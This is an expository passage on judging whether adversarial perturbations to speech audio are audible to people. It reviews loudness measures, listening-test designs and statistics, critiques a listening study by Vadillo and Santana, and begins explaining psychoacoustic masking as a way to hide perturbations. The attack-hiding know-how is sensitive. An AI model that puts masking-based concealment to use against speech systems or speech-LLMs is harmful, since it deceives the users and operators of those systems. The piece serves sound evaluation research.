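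The method assumes that the vocal part is one unbroken stretch, and Vadillo and Santana acknowledge that this suits only single commands. In "turn off the light", the stretch holding 95% of the energy would run from the first word to the last and include any pauses between them. A perturbation that is obvious in a pause would be measured as part of the speech, and averaging over the loud words would hide it. Measuring short windows separately would avoid this, but someone would still have to decide how many windows can contain a loud perturbation before it is unacceptable.

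The split also doesn't account for pitch. According to The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing, people can hear a 3,000 Hz tone at 0 dB on the absolute scale, but a 100 Hz tone has to reach 40 dB. If two perturbations, a 100 Hz hum and a 3,000 Hz whistle, are both played at 30 dB in an otherwise silent room, the hum is inaudible, while the whistle has about 32 times the amplitude a listener needs to hear it. All the measures described so far give the two the same score because their amplitudes are equal.

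This matters for speech commands because human hearing is most sensitive between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a range that keyword spotters also use. Vadillo and Santana seem to have overlooked this sensitivity when they wrote that −30 dB relative to conversation corresponds to the weakest audible signal between 100 Hz and 10 kHz. Smith's table gives thresholds of 40 dB at 100 Hz and 20 dB at 10 kHz, and 30 dB is halfway between them. But between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a 30 dB sound is far above the weakest audible level.

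A formula that works for single words may also fail for other kinds of sound. Vadillo told the University of the Basque Country in 2021 that different audio signals would probably need different measures, and that the problem was still unsolved.

### Measures in recent work

Recent papers often limit the signal-to-noise ratio instead of the peak. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) sets the limit separately for each recording. For a chosen ratio $s$, the perturbation must satisfy

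$$\|v\|_2 \leq \|x\|_2\,10^{-s/20}.$$

A quiet recording therefore allows only a quiet perturbation. This limit suits individual perturbations, but someone who plays a universal perturbation into live speech can't rescale it to match speech that hasn't been recorded yet.

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) require at least 27 dB and call such perturbations nearly imperceptible. They enforce this by keeping every sample of the perturbation below about 1/22 of the clip's root mean square. In the invented clip, this limit allows a peak of 126, or −41.5 dB by the peak measure, which is nearly 10 dB stricter than the customary limit. The invented perturbation, with its peak of 100, would pass even though it is at −9.5 dB in the background.

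Other researchers still rely on an amplitude cap. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) caps the amplitude of a universal sound played before the speech and describes the sound as effectively undetectable. But only background noise can mask a sound played before the speech, so its level relative to the speech is a poor guide to whether people would notice it.

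Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well the signal-to-noise ratio matches human judgement in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. They made 18,000 altered music clips, and 200 volunteers judged how similar these sounded to the originals. The rank correlation between the ratio and the listeners' judgements was 0.18 when people rated similarity on a scale, and 0.26 when they chose the more similar of two versions. A correlation of 1 would mean the ratio put the clips in the same order as the listeners. The best existing measure the researchers tried reached 0.44, and a model they trained on music for this purpose reached 0.65.

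These results probably understate how well the ratio works for added noise. Some of Liu and colleagues' alterations changed the pitch or speed, which can make the waveform very different even when the clip sounds much the same. The clips were also music rather than speech, and the alterations only simulated attacks. Still, the low correlations are a good reason not to treat the ratio as a measure of what people hear.

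*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) reports it alongside POLQA, which predicts how listeners would rate sound quality, and ESTOI, which predicts how intelligible the speech is. Both compare the recording before and after the attack. An ESTOI score can't replace a test of audibility, because people can understand a word and still hear a hiss behind it.

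*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) requires only that the recording remain usable, even if listeners can hear the noise. It compares the noise to that of a typical café or street, where people routinely listen to speech. Listeners gave the altered recordings an average quality score of 3.01, just above the 3 that the paper treats as acceptable.

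## Designs of listening tests and what each can show

Since no loudness formula reliably predicts what people hear, researchers also play the clips to listeners. The results depend heavily on what the researchers ask. Someone who reports nothing odd about a clip might notice a hiss immediately if they could compare the clip with the original.

### Naming the word

In a recognition test, people listen to an altered clip and name the word. Alzantot and colleagues had 23 people label 1,500 altered speech commands without telling them the original word or the attacker's target word. The listeners gave the original word for 89% of the clips, the target word for 0.6% and another word for 9.4%. The attack had changed only the eight lowest bits of some audio samples, so no sample moved by more than 255 on a scale that runs to 32,768.

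Alzantot and colleagues did not report how often people misheard the clean clips, so it is unclear how many of the errors the perturbations caused. Du, Ji and colleagues tested both clean and altered clips in *SirenAttack* (2019). They computed a separate perturbation for each clip, which made a keyword spotter give a chosen wrong word 95% of the time, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22 dB. They recruited 200 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each listener heard 20 clean and 20 altered clips and chose from ten words. Listeners named the right word for 93.5% of the clean clips and 92.0% of the altered ones, and nobody chose the attacker's word. If people misheard Alzantot's clean clips about as often, more than half of the errors in that study would have occurred without the attack.

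Du and colleagues also asked participants whether the clips sounded abnormal. For the altered clips, 38.5% answered "a little noisy" and another 10.5% answered "noisy", so about half noticed noise in clips whose words they recognised almost as well as before. Du and colleagues report no such figures for the clean clips, which also contain room and microphone noise, so some of these answers may have nothing to do with the perturbations. They still call the attack stealthy, partly because few participants thought the noise came from the recording itself, but this is evidence about whether listeners were suspicious rather than whether they could hear the perturbations.

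Recognition is an insensitive measure because people can understand speech through a lot of noise. With only ten possible answers, a listener needs to catch only part of the word, so scores stay near the maximum until the noise is strong. A recognition test can show that listeners can still identify the word, which every adversarial example requires, but not that the change is inaudible.

Asking listeners to transcribe a clip can also miss that they recognise it as speech, even when they can't make out the words. *Can You Hear Me Now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2022) tested the reverse kind of attack, in which a machine recognises a command but people seem to hear only noise. Listeners who heard each clip once transcribed 0.6% of the messages correctly, and a group who could replay the clips got none right. Other listeners heard each clip forwards and backwards and had to say which version contained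 English speech. They were right 70.6% of the time, and another group who judged one clip at a time were right 62.2% of the time.

### Asking whether anything sounds odd

A more direct approach is to play a clip and ask whether anything about it seems unusual. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, did this with six short music clips that a transcription system heard as phrases such as "open the door". For each clip, 25 people listened three times and answered a different question each time:

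1. Did they hear anything abnormal?
2. Now that they knew the clip contained a voice, did they hear any words?
3. Which of eight phrases did they think it contained?

Between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal, depending on the clip, but nobody heard the hidden phrase. Even when listeners had the list of phrases, 104 of their 150 answers were "not sure". Six of the other 46 answers (13%) were correct, about what people would get by guessing among eight phrases.

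Yakura and Sakuma conclude that the perturbations are almost unnoticeable, but their results support only the narrower claim that people don't hear the command. One perturbation had nearly as much power as the cello music it was added to, yet 13 of the 25 listeners reported nothing abnormal. Others described such clips as fuzzy or like a bad phone connection. Without the original for comparison, a listener can easily mistake a perturbation for a poor recording. Yakura and Sakuma also didn't test unaltered music, so we don't know how many people would have called that abnormal.

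In tests of other attacks that hide commands, listeners also noticed noise more often than they understood it. Yakura and Sakuma cite an earlier attack, CommanderSong, in which about 65% of listeners noticed abnormal noise but only 2.2% realised that the lyrics had changed. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), people listening through loudspeakers labelled only 13% of the altered clips as normal audio but recognised fewer than 4% of the commands.

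The instructions also influence the answers. For *GhostPrefix*, the attack on transcription systems that plays a short sound before the speech, 20 people rated the attack sounds mixed in with real notification tones, traffic and door knocks. The researchers told them that all the clips were normal recordings of everyday sounds and asked for their immediate impressions, which encourages people to accept an odd sound as ordinary. Even so, the attack sounds scored 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, depending on the system they targeted, against 4.1 for the real sounds. They scored 2.8 to 3.4 for how unusual they seemed, against 1.7 for the real sounds. The researchers conclude that the attack sounds could plausibly blend into everyday settings, but listeners on average rated them closer to artificial than natural.

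Asking people to look for problems can lead them to report problems in untouched recordings. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) asked 25 people whether recordings were clean or contained unusual noise, artefacts or manipulations. They judged 18% of the untouched recordings not to be clean.

Asking listeners an open question comes closest to how people hear an attack when they aren't expecting one. But their answers are hard to interpret unless they also judge clean clips under the same instructions.

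### Scoring the quality

In a quality test, people score each clip, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is called the mean opinion score. This score is useful for comparing attacks that everyone can hear, but it doesn't give a threshold for audibility. One listener may hear a faint hiss and still give the clip a 5 because it isn't annoying, and another may give a clean recording a 4 because the microphone was poor. Scores also depend on the other clips in the test. A slightly noisy clip seems better after several very noisy ones, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

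The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes two standard tests that reduce these problems by including the original. MUSHRA, short for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor", is for medium-sized impairments. The listener can switch freely between a labelled original and several unlabelled versions, and scores each version from 0 to 100. One unlabelled version, the hidden reference, is identical to the original. Another, the anchor, is deliberately poor, usually the original with everything above 3.5 kHz removed. The anchor gives listeners a common idea of what a low score means. The hidden reference helps identify unreliable listeners, since someone who often gives it a low score is probably not hearing the differences or not trying.

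The other standard, ITU-R BS.1116, is for small impairments. The listener hears the labelled original and two unlabelled clips, one of which is the original again, and grades the unlabelled clips. The scale runs from 5.0 (imperceptible) through 4.0 (perceptible but not annoying) to 1.0 (very annoying). The standard calls for trained listeners and a controlled listening room.

BS.1116 is the better choice for a perturbation meant to be barely audible, because the listener must identify the altered clip. MUSHRA suits plainly audible changes. *Dompteur* (2021), for example, used it to check that a defence forces attackers to make audible changes. Asking listeners to rank several attacks tells us even less about audibility, because a clip can rank first among four and still be noisy.

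### ABX tests

In an ABX test, the listener hears clip A, clip B and then X, which is a repeat of either A or B chosen at random. The listener says which one X was. In tests of adversarial perturbations, either A or B is clean and the other is altered. Someone who can't hear any difference has to guess and will be right half the time. Vadillo and Santana used this design in their study of universal perturbations.

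In an ABX test, the listener hears the original and the attacked clip, then says which of them a third clip matches. The listener doesn't need to know what an attack sounds like or which clip is the original, so personal standards for what counts as "noisy" don't affect the answer. The test is also much stricter than everyday listening, because someone talking to a smart speaker never hears a clean copy of the same command to compare. An ABX test therefore shows whether people can hear the difference under good conditions, but not whether they would notice it in use.

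Suppose that a listener truly hears the difference in a share $d$ of the trials and guesses in the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so the expected share of correct answers is

$$p = d + \frac{1-d}{2} = \frac{1+d}{2}.$$

A score of 60% therefore means that people heard the difference in about 20% of trials, and a score of 75% means about 50%. The formula simplifies by treating hearing as all or nothing, when a faint impression can make a guess slightly better than chance. It is still useful because readers might otherwise take "only 60% correct" to mean that the test found almost nothing.

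To decide whether a score is better than guessing, researchers calculate how often a pure guesser would do at least as well. With $n$ trials and $k$ correct answers, this probability is

$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

With 36 trials, a listener who guesses gets 18 right on average. The chance of guessing 23 or more correctly is 6.6%, and the chance for 24 or more is 3.3%. A listener therefore needs at least 24 correct answers, or 67%, for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

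### Same or different

In a simpler design, listeners hear two clips and say whether they are identical. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, 35 people judged 30 pairs this way, with no time limit and as many replays as they wanted. One clip was altered in 21 pairs, and the clips in the other nine were identical.

The identical pairs are essential because chance is no longer 50%. Someone who answered "different" every time would be right on 70% of these pairs without hearing anything. If people call a share $h$ of the altered pairs different, and a share $f$ of the identical pairs, the same model of hearing and guessing gives

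$$h = d + (1-d)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{h-f}{1-f}.$$

The same correction works for open questions, provided that the study also includes clean clips.

Ettenhofer and colleagues asked the same 25 people several types of question, so the designs can be compared. The table shows the answers for their least audible attack, which hides an individual perturbation under louder parts of the speech. The values in the last column are calculated from the published percentages using the formulas above.

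| Question | Untouched recordings | Altered recordings | Estimated share heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this clip clean? | 82% yes | 36% yes | 56% |
| Are these two clips identical? | 90% yes | 44% yes | 51% |
| Which of these two is the original? | 50% by guessing | 80% correct | 60% |

After correcting for false alarms and guessing, the answers to all three questions suggest that people heard the perturbation a little more than half of the time. Each estimate is based on about 50 answers, so their close agreement is partly luck. Without the corrections, the results seem to conflict, and an attacker could report that 44% of answers found no difference while a critic could report that 80% picked out the original. The same people transcribed every version of the speech correctly, so a recognition test alone would have shown no effect.

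*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* also used three types of question, and its raw figures for the same kind of attack range from 71% to 89%.

Listeners can hear that two clips differ without knowing which one is altered. With Ettenhofer and colleagues' simplest attack, nobody called the two clips identical, yet only 80% of answers identified the original, because listeners sometimes preferred the altered clip. An ABX test avoids this problem because listeners only have to say which of two clips a third one matches.

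### When the score is close to chance

A listening test can give a score that isn't significantly above chance (50%) even when people sometimes hear the perturbation. Researchers who want to show that a perturbation is inaudible often conclude from such a score that people can't hear it. For example, *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) reports an ABX test with 25 pairs, completed by 19 online participants, and treats the p-value of 0.142 as establishing that the attack fools human listeners. Guessing would give a result at least this far from 50% about one time in seven, but people who sometimes hear the difference could easily produce the same result.

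A small test will usually miss a faint but real difference. If people hear the perturbation in 20% of trials, a 36-trial test has only about a 25% chance of reaching the required 24 correct answers, compared with about 90% if they hear it in half of the trials. A non-significant result from 36 trials is therefore reasonable evidence that people hear the perturbation in fewer than half of trials, but only weak evidence that they hear it in fewer than a fifth.

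Supporting a claim of inaudibility requires an equivalence test. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest share of trials in which people may hear the difference before it matters. They then test whether the score is low enough to rule out that much hearing. With a margin of 20%, the score to rule out is 60%, and the number of correct answers $k$ has to satisfy

$$P(X \leq k \mid n,\ p = 0.6) \leq 0.05.$$

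With 36 trials, this means 16 or fewer correct answers, which is below the average for guessing. Even if the perturbation is completely inaudible, the test has only a 31% chance of succeeding. It takes about 160 trials to raise that chance to 80%, and more than 600 if the margin is 10%. The right margin depends on the attack. A perturbation that listeners hear one time in five may be acceptable for an attack that happens once, but if it played all day, they would soon notice it.

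An early ABX study, *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (2018), shows why the choice of statistical test matters. Eight people judged each of 50 pairs and were right 54% of the time, and the paper calls the clips indistinguishable. If the 400 answers were independent, guessing would produce a score at least this high about 6% of the time, and one or two more correct answers would have made the result significant. The score would be very unlikely if people heard the difference in 20% of trials, so it passes an equivalence test with that margin, but it fails with a margin of 10%. It is fair to conclude that listeners heard the difference rarely, if at all, which is more informative than calling the result "significant" or "not significant".

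An ABX result applies only to the two sounds that people compared. In this study, both clips in each pair, including the "original", had been rebuilt from a spectrogram, which can add distortion. That distortion may have masked a perturbation that people would hear in a normal recording. In the voice-spoofing study too, the clip without the perturbation was already artificial speech.

### Many answers from few people

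A set of 160 answers could come from 160 people or from eight people who each answered 20 times. Repeated trials can show whether a particular person hears the difference. Suppose ten people each do ten trials, and one always hears the perturbation while the others guess. The expected total is 55 correct answers out of 100, and significance requires 59, so the pooled result will probably not be significant. But one listener has ten out of ten, which a guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring. If all ten listeners were guessing, the chance that any of them would get a perfect score is still only about 1%.

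*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* reports an ABX test in which audio and multimedia experts generally could not hear the perturbations, although the results differed somewhat between participants and between clips. An average can hide a listener with unusually good hearing or a clip with an obvious hiss.

Repeated answers from one person are also less informative about people in general. If each listener gives $m$ answers and the answers of one listener have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth only about

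$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With eight listeners, 20 answers each and a correlation of just 0.05, the 160 answers count as about 82. This doesn't invalidate the ordinary test against chance, since pure guesses are independent even when they come from the same person. It does matter for an equivalence test, which has to rule out the possibility that some people hear the difference. The same problem arises if many people judge only a few clips.

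### Online listeners, headphones and volume

Most of these studies recruited people online, which is cheap but gives researchers little control. Participants who aren't paying attention to an ABX test guess, which moves the score towards 50% and makes an attack look harder to hear. If a quarter of the participants guess throughout, and the rest hear the difference half of the time and guess otherwise, the expected score falls from 75% to 69%.

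Lepori and Firestone checked that participants had working sound and were paying attention. Before the test, participants had to identify a recording of Bach as music. During some of the experiments, a plain tone occasionally replaced the usual clips, and participants had to press a specific button when they heard it. On average, 23% of participants failed at least one requirement and were left out of the analysis, but the findings remained significant with everyone included. An ABX test of a faint perturbation should include some trials with a difference that anyone with working equipment can hear. Without them, a score of 50% could mean that the perturbation is inaudible or that people weren't listening.

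The test website can also reveal the answer. Ettenhofer and colleagues used an audio player that shows a small picture of the sound wave. A steady noise can make the quiet stretches look thicker, so some participants may have seen a difference they couldn't hear.

Headphones usually make faint sounds easier to hear because they bring the sound close to the ear and reduce room noise and echo. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, people who tried to write down the hidden commands had a word error rate of 94% with loudspeakers and 72% with headphones. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' survey, 64% of participants used headphones and the rest used loudspeakers, so the averages combine two different listening conditions. *GhostPrefix* asked all participants to wear headphones in a quiet place, but some may not have done so.

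Playback volume can determine whether listeners hear a perturbation, and it is hard to control online. If someone plays speech at 60 dB, a perturbation 40 dB below it reaches the ear at 20 dB, and ordinary room noise of about 30 dB may cover it even in the pauses. If the listener turns the volume up by 15 dB, the perturbation rises to 35 dB and may become audible, although it is still 40 dB below the speech. In a laboratory, researchers can measure the playback level and use the same one for everyone. Online, they can ask people to adjust a sample of speech to a comfortable volume and leave it there, but they can't measure the level that reaches the ear.

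## The Basque listening study

Vadillo and Santana used three of these designs in one experiment. Their listeners named the word in each clip, rated how natural the clip sounded, and then took an ABX test. The preprint reports results for 18 people, 12 men and 6 women, none of whom had taken part in the research. The journal version, *On the human evaluation of universal audio adversarial perturbations* (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022), had 36 listeners. In both versions, they conclude that the usual distortion measures are not a reliable guide to what people perceive. All the detailed results below come from the preprint.

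### The clips and the questions

Every altered clip contained a single-class universal perturbation, built with UAP-HC under the L2 limit of 0.1. Vadillo and Santana picked clean clips that the network labelled correctly, along with altered clips that it mislabelled.

Vadillo and Santana also sorted the clips by loudness, because a perturbation may be easier to hear in some recordings than in others. They measured loudness as the mean decibel level of the sound file, which is different from the level of the sound that reaches the ear. About 99% of the clips in the dataset fall between 30 and 85 dB. They called clips below 50 dB low intensity, clips from 50 to 70 dB medium, and clips above 70 dB high. A level of 50 dB corresponds to an average amplitude of 316, and 70 dB to 3,162, on a scale that runs to 32,768.

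The experiment used nine sets of clips, three for each loudness band. Two people listened to each set, so each person heard clips from only one band, and each band had six listeners.

In the first part, each person heard 12 clips, about half of them altered. They named the command and rated the clip on this scale:

1. The clip clearly contains an artificial sound or noise.
2. It contains a slight artificial sound that a poor microphone or the surroundings probably don't explain.
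3. Not sure.
4. Any noise probably has an ordinary cause, such as the microphone or the room.
5. The clip clearly contains no artificial perturbation.

A listener who hears a hiss can still give a 4, so the scale measures suspicion more than audibility. In the second part, each listener did six ABX trials with a clean and an altered version of the same clip and said how confident they were in each answer.

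### Naming the word and judging the sound

The listeners named the wrong word in 13 of 216 answers: nine of the 110 about clean clips (8%) and four of the 106 about altered clips (4%). The lower error rate for altered clips could easily be due to chance. The two groups also had a different mix of words, with "down" the word in 22 of the answers about clean clips but only two of those about altered clips. Listeners got the word right in 102 of 106 answers about clips that the network always got wrong, so the perturbations left the speech understandable.

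Clean clips got a naturalness rating of 4 or 5 in 65.5% of answers, and altered clips in only 33%. Vadillo and Santana found this difference significant at the 1% level.

Listeners did not rate clean clips as natural in about a third of their answers, which isn't surprising because volunteers recorded the clips on their own phones and laptops. The correction for false alarms used in same-or-different tests also applies here, and it suggests that listeners noticed something unnatural in about half of the altered clips.

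That average combines bands with very different results. Among the quiet clips, 87% of the altered ones got a 1 or 2, compared with 15% of the clean ones. After the same correction, listeners noticed an artificial sound in about 85% of the quiet altered clips, even though they had no original to compare them with. Among the loud clips, altered ones got a 4 or 5 more often than clean ones.

Listeners knew from the scale that some clips might contain artificial sounds, so they were probably more alert than someone using a voice assistant. But they judged the clean clips under the same instructions, so alertness alone can't explain the gap between 87% and 15%.

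### The ABX results

The ABX results show the same pattern. The last column gives the share of trials in which people heard the difference, $d$, calculated from the success rate, $p$, using $p = (1+d)/2$.

| Clips | Correct answers | Success rate | 95% interval | Estimated share heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 | 97.2% | 85% to 99% | 94% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 | 91.7% | 78% to 98% | 83% |
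| Loud | 20 of 36 | 55.6% | 38% to 72% | 11% |

People could nearly always tell the clean clip from the altered one in the quiet and medium bands. In the loud band, they did only slightly better than guessing. Someone who guessed every time would get at least 20 of 36 right about 31% of the time.

The listeners' confidence matched their success. They were highly confident in more than 75% of their answers about quiet and medium clips, but reported low confidence in 75% of their answers about loud ones. The preprint does not report how often the remaining, more confident answers about loud clips were correct. If nearly all of them were, the perturbation was probably audible in a few loud clips and hidden in the rest.

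The difference between the bands is too large to be due to chance in 36 trials, since the intervals for medium and loud clips don't overlap. Different people listened to each band, but less attentive listeners or worse headphones in the loud band are unlikely to explain the drop from 92% to 56% on their own, especially as the naturalness ratings also changed with loudness.

### Why the loudness of the clip matters

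The same perturbation is relatively louder in a quiet recording, and a rough calculation shows how large this effect is. A perturbation at the size limit has a root mean square of about 26 on the 16-bit scale, or 28 dB. The mean absolute amplitude is never higher than the root mean square, and for noise with a bell-shaped distribution it is about 20% lower. That gives a mean amplitude of about 21, or 26 dB, which leads to these relative levels:

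| Clips | Mean level of the clip | Perturbation relative to the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 30 to 50 dB | −4 to −24 dB |
| Medium | 50 to 70 dB | −24 to −44 dB |
| Loud | 70 to 85 dB | −44 to −59 dB |

The perturbation is almost as loud as the clip in the quietest recordings, but its amplitude is about a thousandth of the clip's in the loudest.

The calculation assumes that Vadillo and Santana applied the limit of 0.1 to samples scaled between −1 and 1. They do not state this in the preprint, and their loudness bands clearly use the 16-bit scale, because samples between −1 and 1 could never give a positive level in decibels. But the assumption is almost certainly right. They built their classifier on TensorFlow code, and TensorFlow's standard reader of sound files converts 16-bit samples to the range from −1 to 1, according to its documentation, *decode wav*.

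Vadillo and Santana's loudness figures also support the view that the limit applies to samples scaled from −1 to 1. If it applied to 16-bit samples, no sample of the perturbation could exceed 0.1, which is −20 dB. In a clip with a peak of 10,000, or 80 dB, the peak relative loudness would then be −100 dB or lower. The averages they report for spoken commands are much higher, between −40 and −48 dB.

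Vadillo and Santana demonstrate the effect on their web page by adding one perturbation to a quiet, a medium and a loud clip.

The levels in the table are averages over whole clips, but the perturbation should be easier to hear in the pauses. Nafez and colleagues, whose perturbations against transcription systems are spread evenly over time, conclude that the noise may be faintly audible in pauses, though they did not test this with listeners. Automatic measures predicted near-perfect intelligibility for their altered speech but only fair to good quality, and they attribute the lower quality mainly to noise in the silences between words.

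Loud recordings probably help to hide the perturbation in the pauses too. If a recording is loud because the microphone's gain was high, its room noise is also louder. This wouldn't help an attacker who plays the perturbation in a room while someone is talking. Louder speech hides the perturbation better during the word, but the room is just as quiet before and after it. The result for loud clips therefore applies to perturbations added to sound files and may overstate how well the perturbation would be hidden in an attack on live speech.

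### What the study shows about the −32 dB limit

Vadillo and Santana conclude that people can detect perturbations far below the customary limit of −32 dB. Their perturbations averaged far below that limit across the whole validation set, but they do not report averages for the clips that people heard, and the quiet clips may not have met the limit.

The invented clip from the discussion of loudness measures gives a rough idea. Its peak was about 20 dB above its mean level, and the perturbation had a peak of 100, or 40 dB. If other clips have the same gap between peak and mean, a clip with a mean level of $L$ has a peak relative loudness of

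$$40 - (L + 20) = 20 - L \ \text{dB}.$$

A clip then needs a mean level of at least 52 dB to meet the limit of −32 dB, and the whole quiet band is below that level. Real clips and the perturbations' peaks vary, but many of the quiet clips probably exceeded the limit. The customary measure would have flagged those clips, so it is unsurprising that people heard the perturbation in them.

The medium clips are much better evidence against the customary limit. By the same estimate, their peak relative loudness ranges from −30 to −50 dB, so nearly all of them meet the limit, but listeners gave 33 correct answers out of 36. Even if the true rate of correct answers were 78%, the lower end of the interval, listeners would have heard the difference in more than half of the trials. A perturbation can therefore be well within the limit and still be easy to hear next to the original.

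Vadillo and Santana found the main difference in naturalness ratings among the quiet clips, so it is less clear whether people would notice the perturbation in medium clips without hearing the original.

### How much the loud clips prove

Vadillo and Santana write that loud clips with perturbations are not distinguishable from the clean versions. The data are too weak to support this. The interval for the success rate reaches 72%, which would mean that people heard the difference in 44% of trials and guessed in the rest. To rule out detection in a fifth of the 36 trials, the listeners would have had to give 16 or fewer correct answers, and they gave 20.

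Adding listeners would narrow the interval slowly. With 72 trials and the same success rate, it would run from about 43% to 67%, which is still consistent with detection in about a third of trials.

The published interval is also somewhat too narrow, because it treats the 36 answers as independent. Six people gave them, and two people judged each of the 18 pairs of clips. If one pair had an obvious hiss, both of its listeners would probably have heard it. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* shows how much this can matter. In its ABX test, 15 audio and multimedia researchers judged the same 12 pairs and were right 59% of the time. A simple binomial test on those 180 answers gives a p-value of about 0.01. The study instead allowed for differences between people and between clips, and the lower limit for the average success rate was 47.8%, which is below chance, so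 the result was not significant. The listeners in that study probably heard some of the perturbations, but it remains uncertain whether people in general would beat chance on clips in general.

That study also gave each listener two easy pairs, with a strong attack that anyone paying attention should hear. Vadillo and Santana report no such checks. Their quiet clips could have served as checks, but the six people who judged the loud clips never heard them. Some of those six may have had poor headphones or a noisy room, and they could still have named the words correctly.

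*Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026), a pilot study of synthetic speech, shows why easy trials are useful and why small samples are unreliable. The author was the only listener and did six ABX trials at each of five levels of degradation. In order of increasing degradation, the scores were 83%, 17%, 33%, 83% and 67%, which are too erratic to measure audibility. But the author also got all six easy control trials right, so the equipment could at least reproduce that kind of damage and the listener could hear it. Vadillo and Santana's listeners also did six trials each, so even their individual scores would show little about who could hear the perturbation.

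Playback volume is also uncertain. Vadillo and Santana recommend headphones on their demonstration page, but the preprint doesn't specify the equipment or volume used in the experiment. A person who hears only quiet clips may turn the volume up. If one listener's clips average 40 dB and another's average 75 dB, and both adjust the volume until the speech is equally loud, the perturbation reaches the first listener's ear 35 dB louder. If nobody adjusted the volume, the perturbation was equally loud for everyone, and the loud clips masked it better.

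Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the volume. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) tested how well 112 student volunteers could hear low-frequency interference, and each person used headphones or a loudspeaker at the same volume for the whole session. If each of Vadillo and Santana's listeners had heard all three bands at a fixed volume, differences in equipment and attention would have affected every band equally.

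### An attack that is both effective and hidden

The loud clips look promising for an attacker, but the study does not show how often the perturbation fools the network on them, because Vadillo and Santana used only altered clips that the network had misclassified.

The attack probably succeeds less often on loud clips, because the fooling ratio falls as the perturbation gets quieter relative to the clip. A perturbation that fools the classifier on 75% of all clips could have a much lower fooling ratio on the loud clips, where people struggle to hear it. Reporting the fooling ratio for each band would have settled this without more listeners.

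The study also can't show how often people would hear the perturbation across the whole dataset. It gave the three bands equal weight, but they are not equally common among the recordings, so an average of the three ABX results would be meaningless.

### Other kinds of perturbation

The listeners heard only one kind of attack, built for one network under one size limit. The results could be quite different for a method that put the same energy at frequencies people hear less well, or concentrated it within the spoken word.

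Vadillo and Santana's evidence on individual perturbations is weaker than their wording suggests. They describe the ones they made with DeepFool as "undoubtedly imperceptible", based on an initial trial, and add that other researchers had reached the same conclusion for images, but they report no listening test. The claim is plausible for DeepFool, which looks for a perturbation close to the smallest that changes the classifier's output, but it doesn't hold for individual perturbations in general. In the test by Du and colleagues on the same task, people described about half of the clips with individual perturbations as noisy.

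Later researchers have sometimes cited the study for more than it shows. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, cite the journal version as showing that people generally judge adversarial noise as artificial. In the preprint, this was true of quiet clips but not of loud ones. Dettmer and colleagues' own attack makes some frequencies stronger or weaker, as a different microphone might, without adding noise. They argue that the result sounds more natural, and suggest a listening study like Vadillo and Santana's to compare the two kinds of attack.

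## Models of hearing and perturbations hidden by masking

In the Basque study, people easily heard perturbations in quiet recordings and often missed them in loud ones. Much of this difference is probably due to masking, in which a loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency or time. Models of hearing predict how strong an added sound can be, at each moment and frequency, before people notice it. An attacker can use these predictions to put a perturbation where the recording will mask it. This works fairly well for a perturbation made for one recording, but a universal perturbation has to be masked by recordings the attacker has never heard.

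### Masking in frequency and time

A loud tone at 1,000 Hz makes it harder to hear a quieter tone at 1,100 Hz, but has little effect on one at 5,000 Hz. This effect is called masking, and the louder sound is the masker. A masker affects frequencies above its own more than those below, especially when it is very loud. MP3 compression uses masking to shrink music files by discarding detail that the rest of the music would mask.

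Masking also works across time. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019), the researcher Lea Schönherr explains that while the ear is processing a sound at one frequency, people can't hear other quiet sounds for a few milliseconds. According to *Dompteur*, hearing takes up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover fully after a loud sound. A loud sound can also hide a quieter one that comes just before it, though this effect is much weaker.

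A spoken command can therefore hide a perturbation during the word and briefly afterwards, but hardly at all before it. Elsewhere in the clip, only the background noise can hide it.

### Computing a masking threshold

Qin, Carlini and colleagues give a full recipe in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds. For each window they compute the spectrum, which gives a level $p(k)$ in decibels at each frequency step $k$. The attacker doesn't know how loudly a listener will play the file. The recipe assumes that the loudest component is at 96 dB and shifts the others by the same amount:

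$$\bar p(k) = 96 - \max_k p(k) + p(k).$$

The next step is to find the maskers. A component counts as one if it is at least as strong as its immediate neighbours, loud enough to hear in silence, and the strongest within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that reflect how the ear groups frequencies:

$$b(f) = 13\arctan\left(\frac{0.76f}{1000}\right) + 3.5\arctan\left(\left(\frac{f}{7500}\right)^2\right).$$

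Near 1,000 Hz, one Bark is about 160 Hz wide.

Each masker then gets its own threshold, which falls off on both sides. A masker with level $L$ at position $b_m$ hides sounds at position $b$ up to the level

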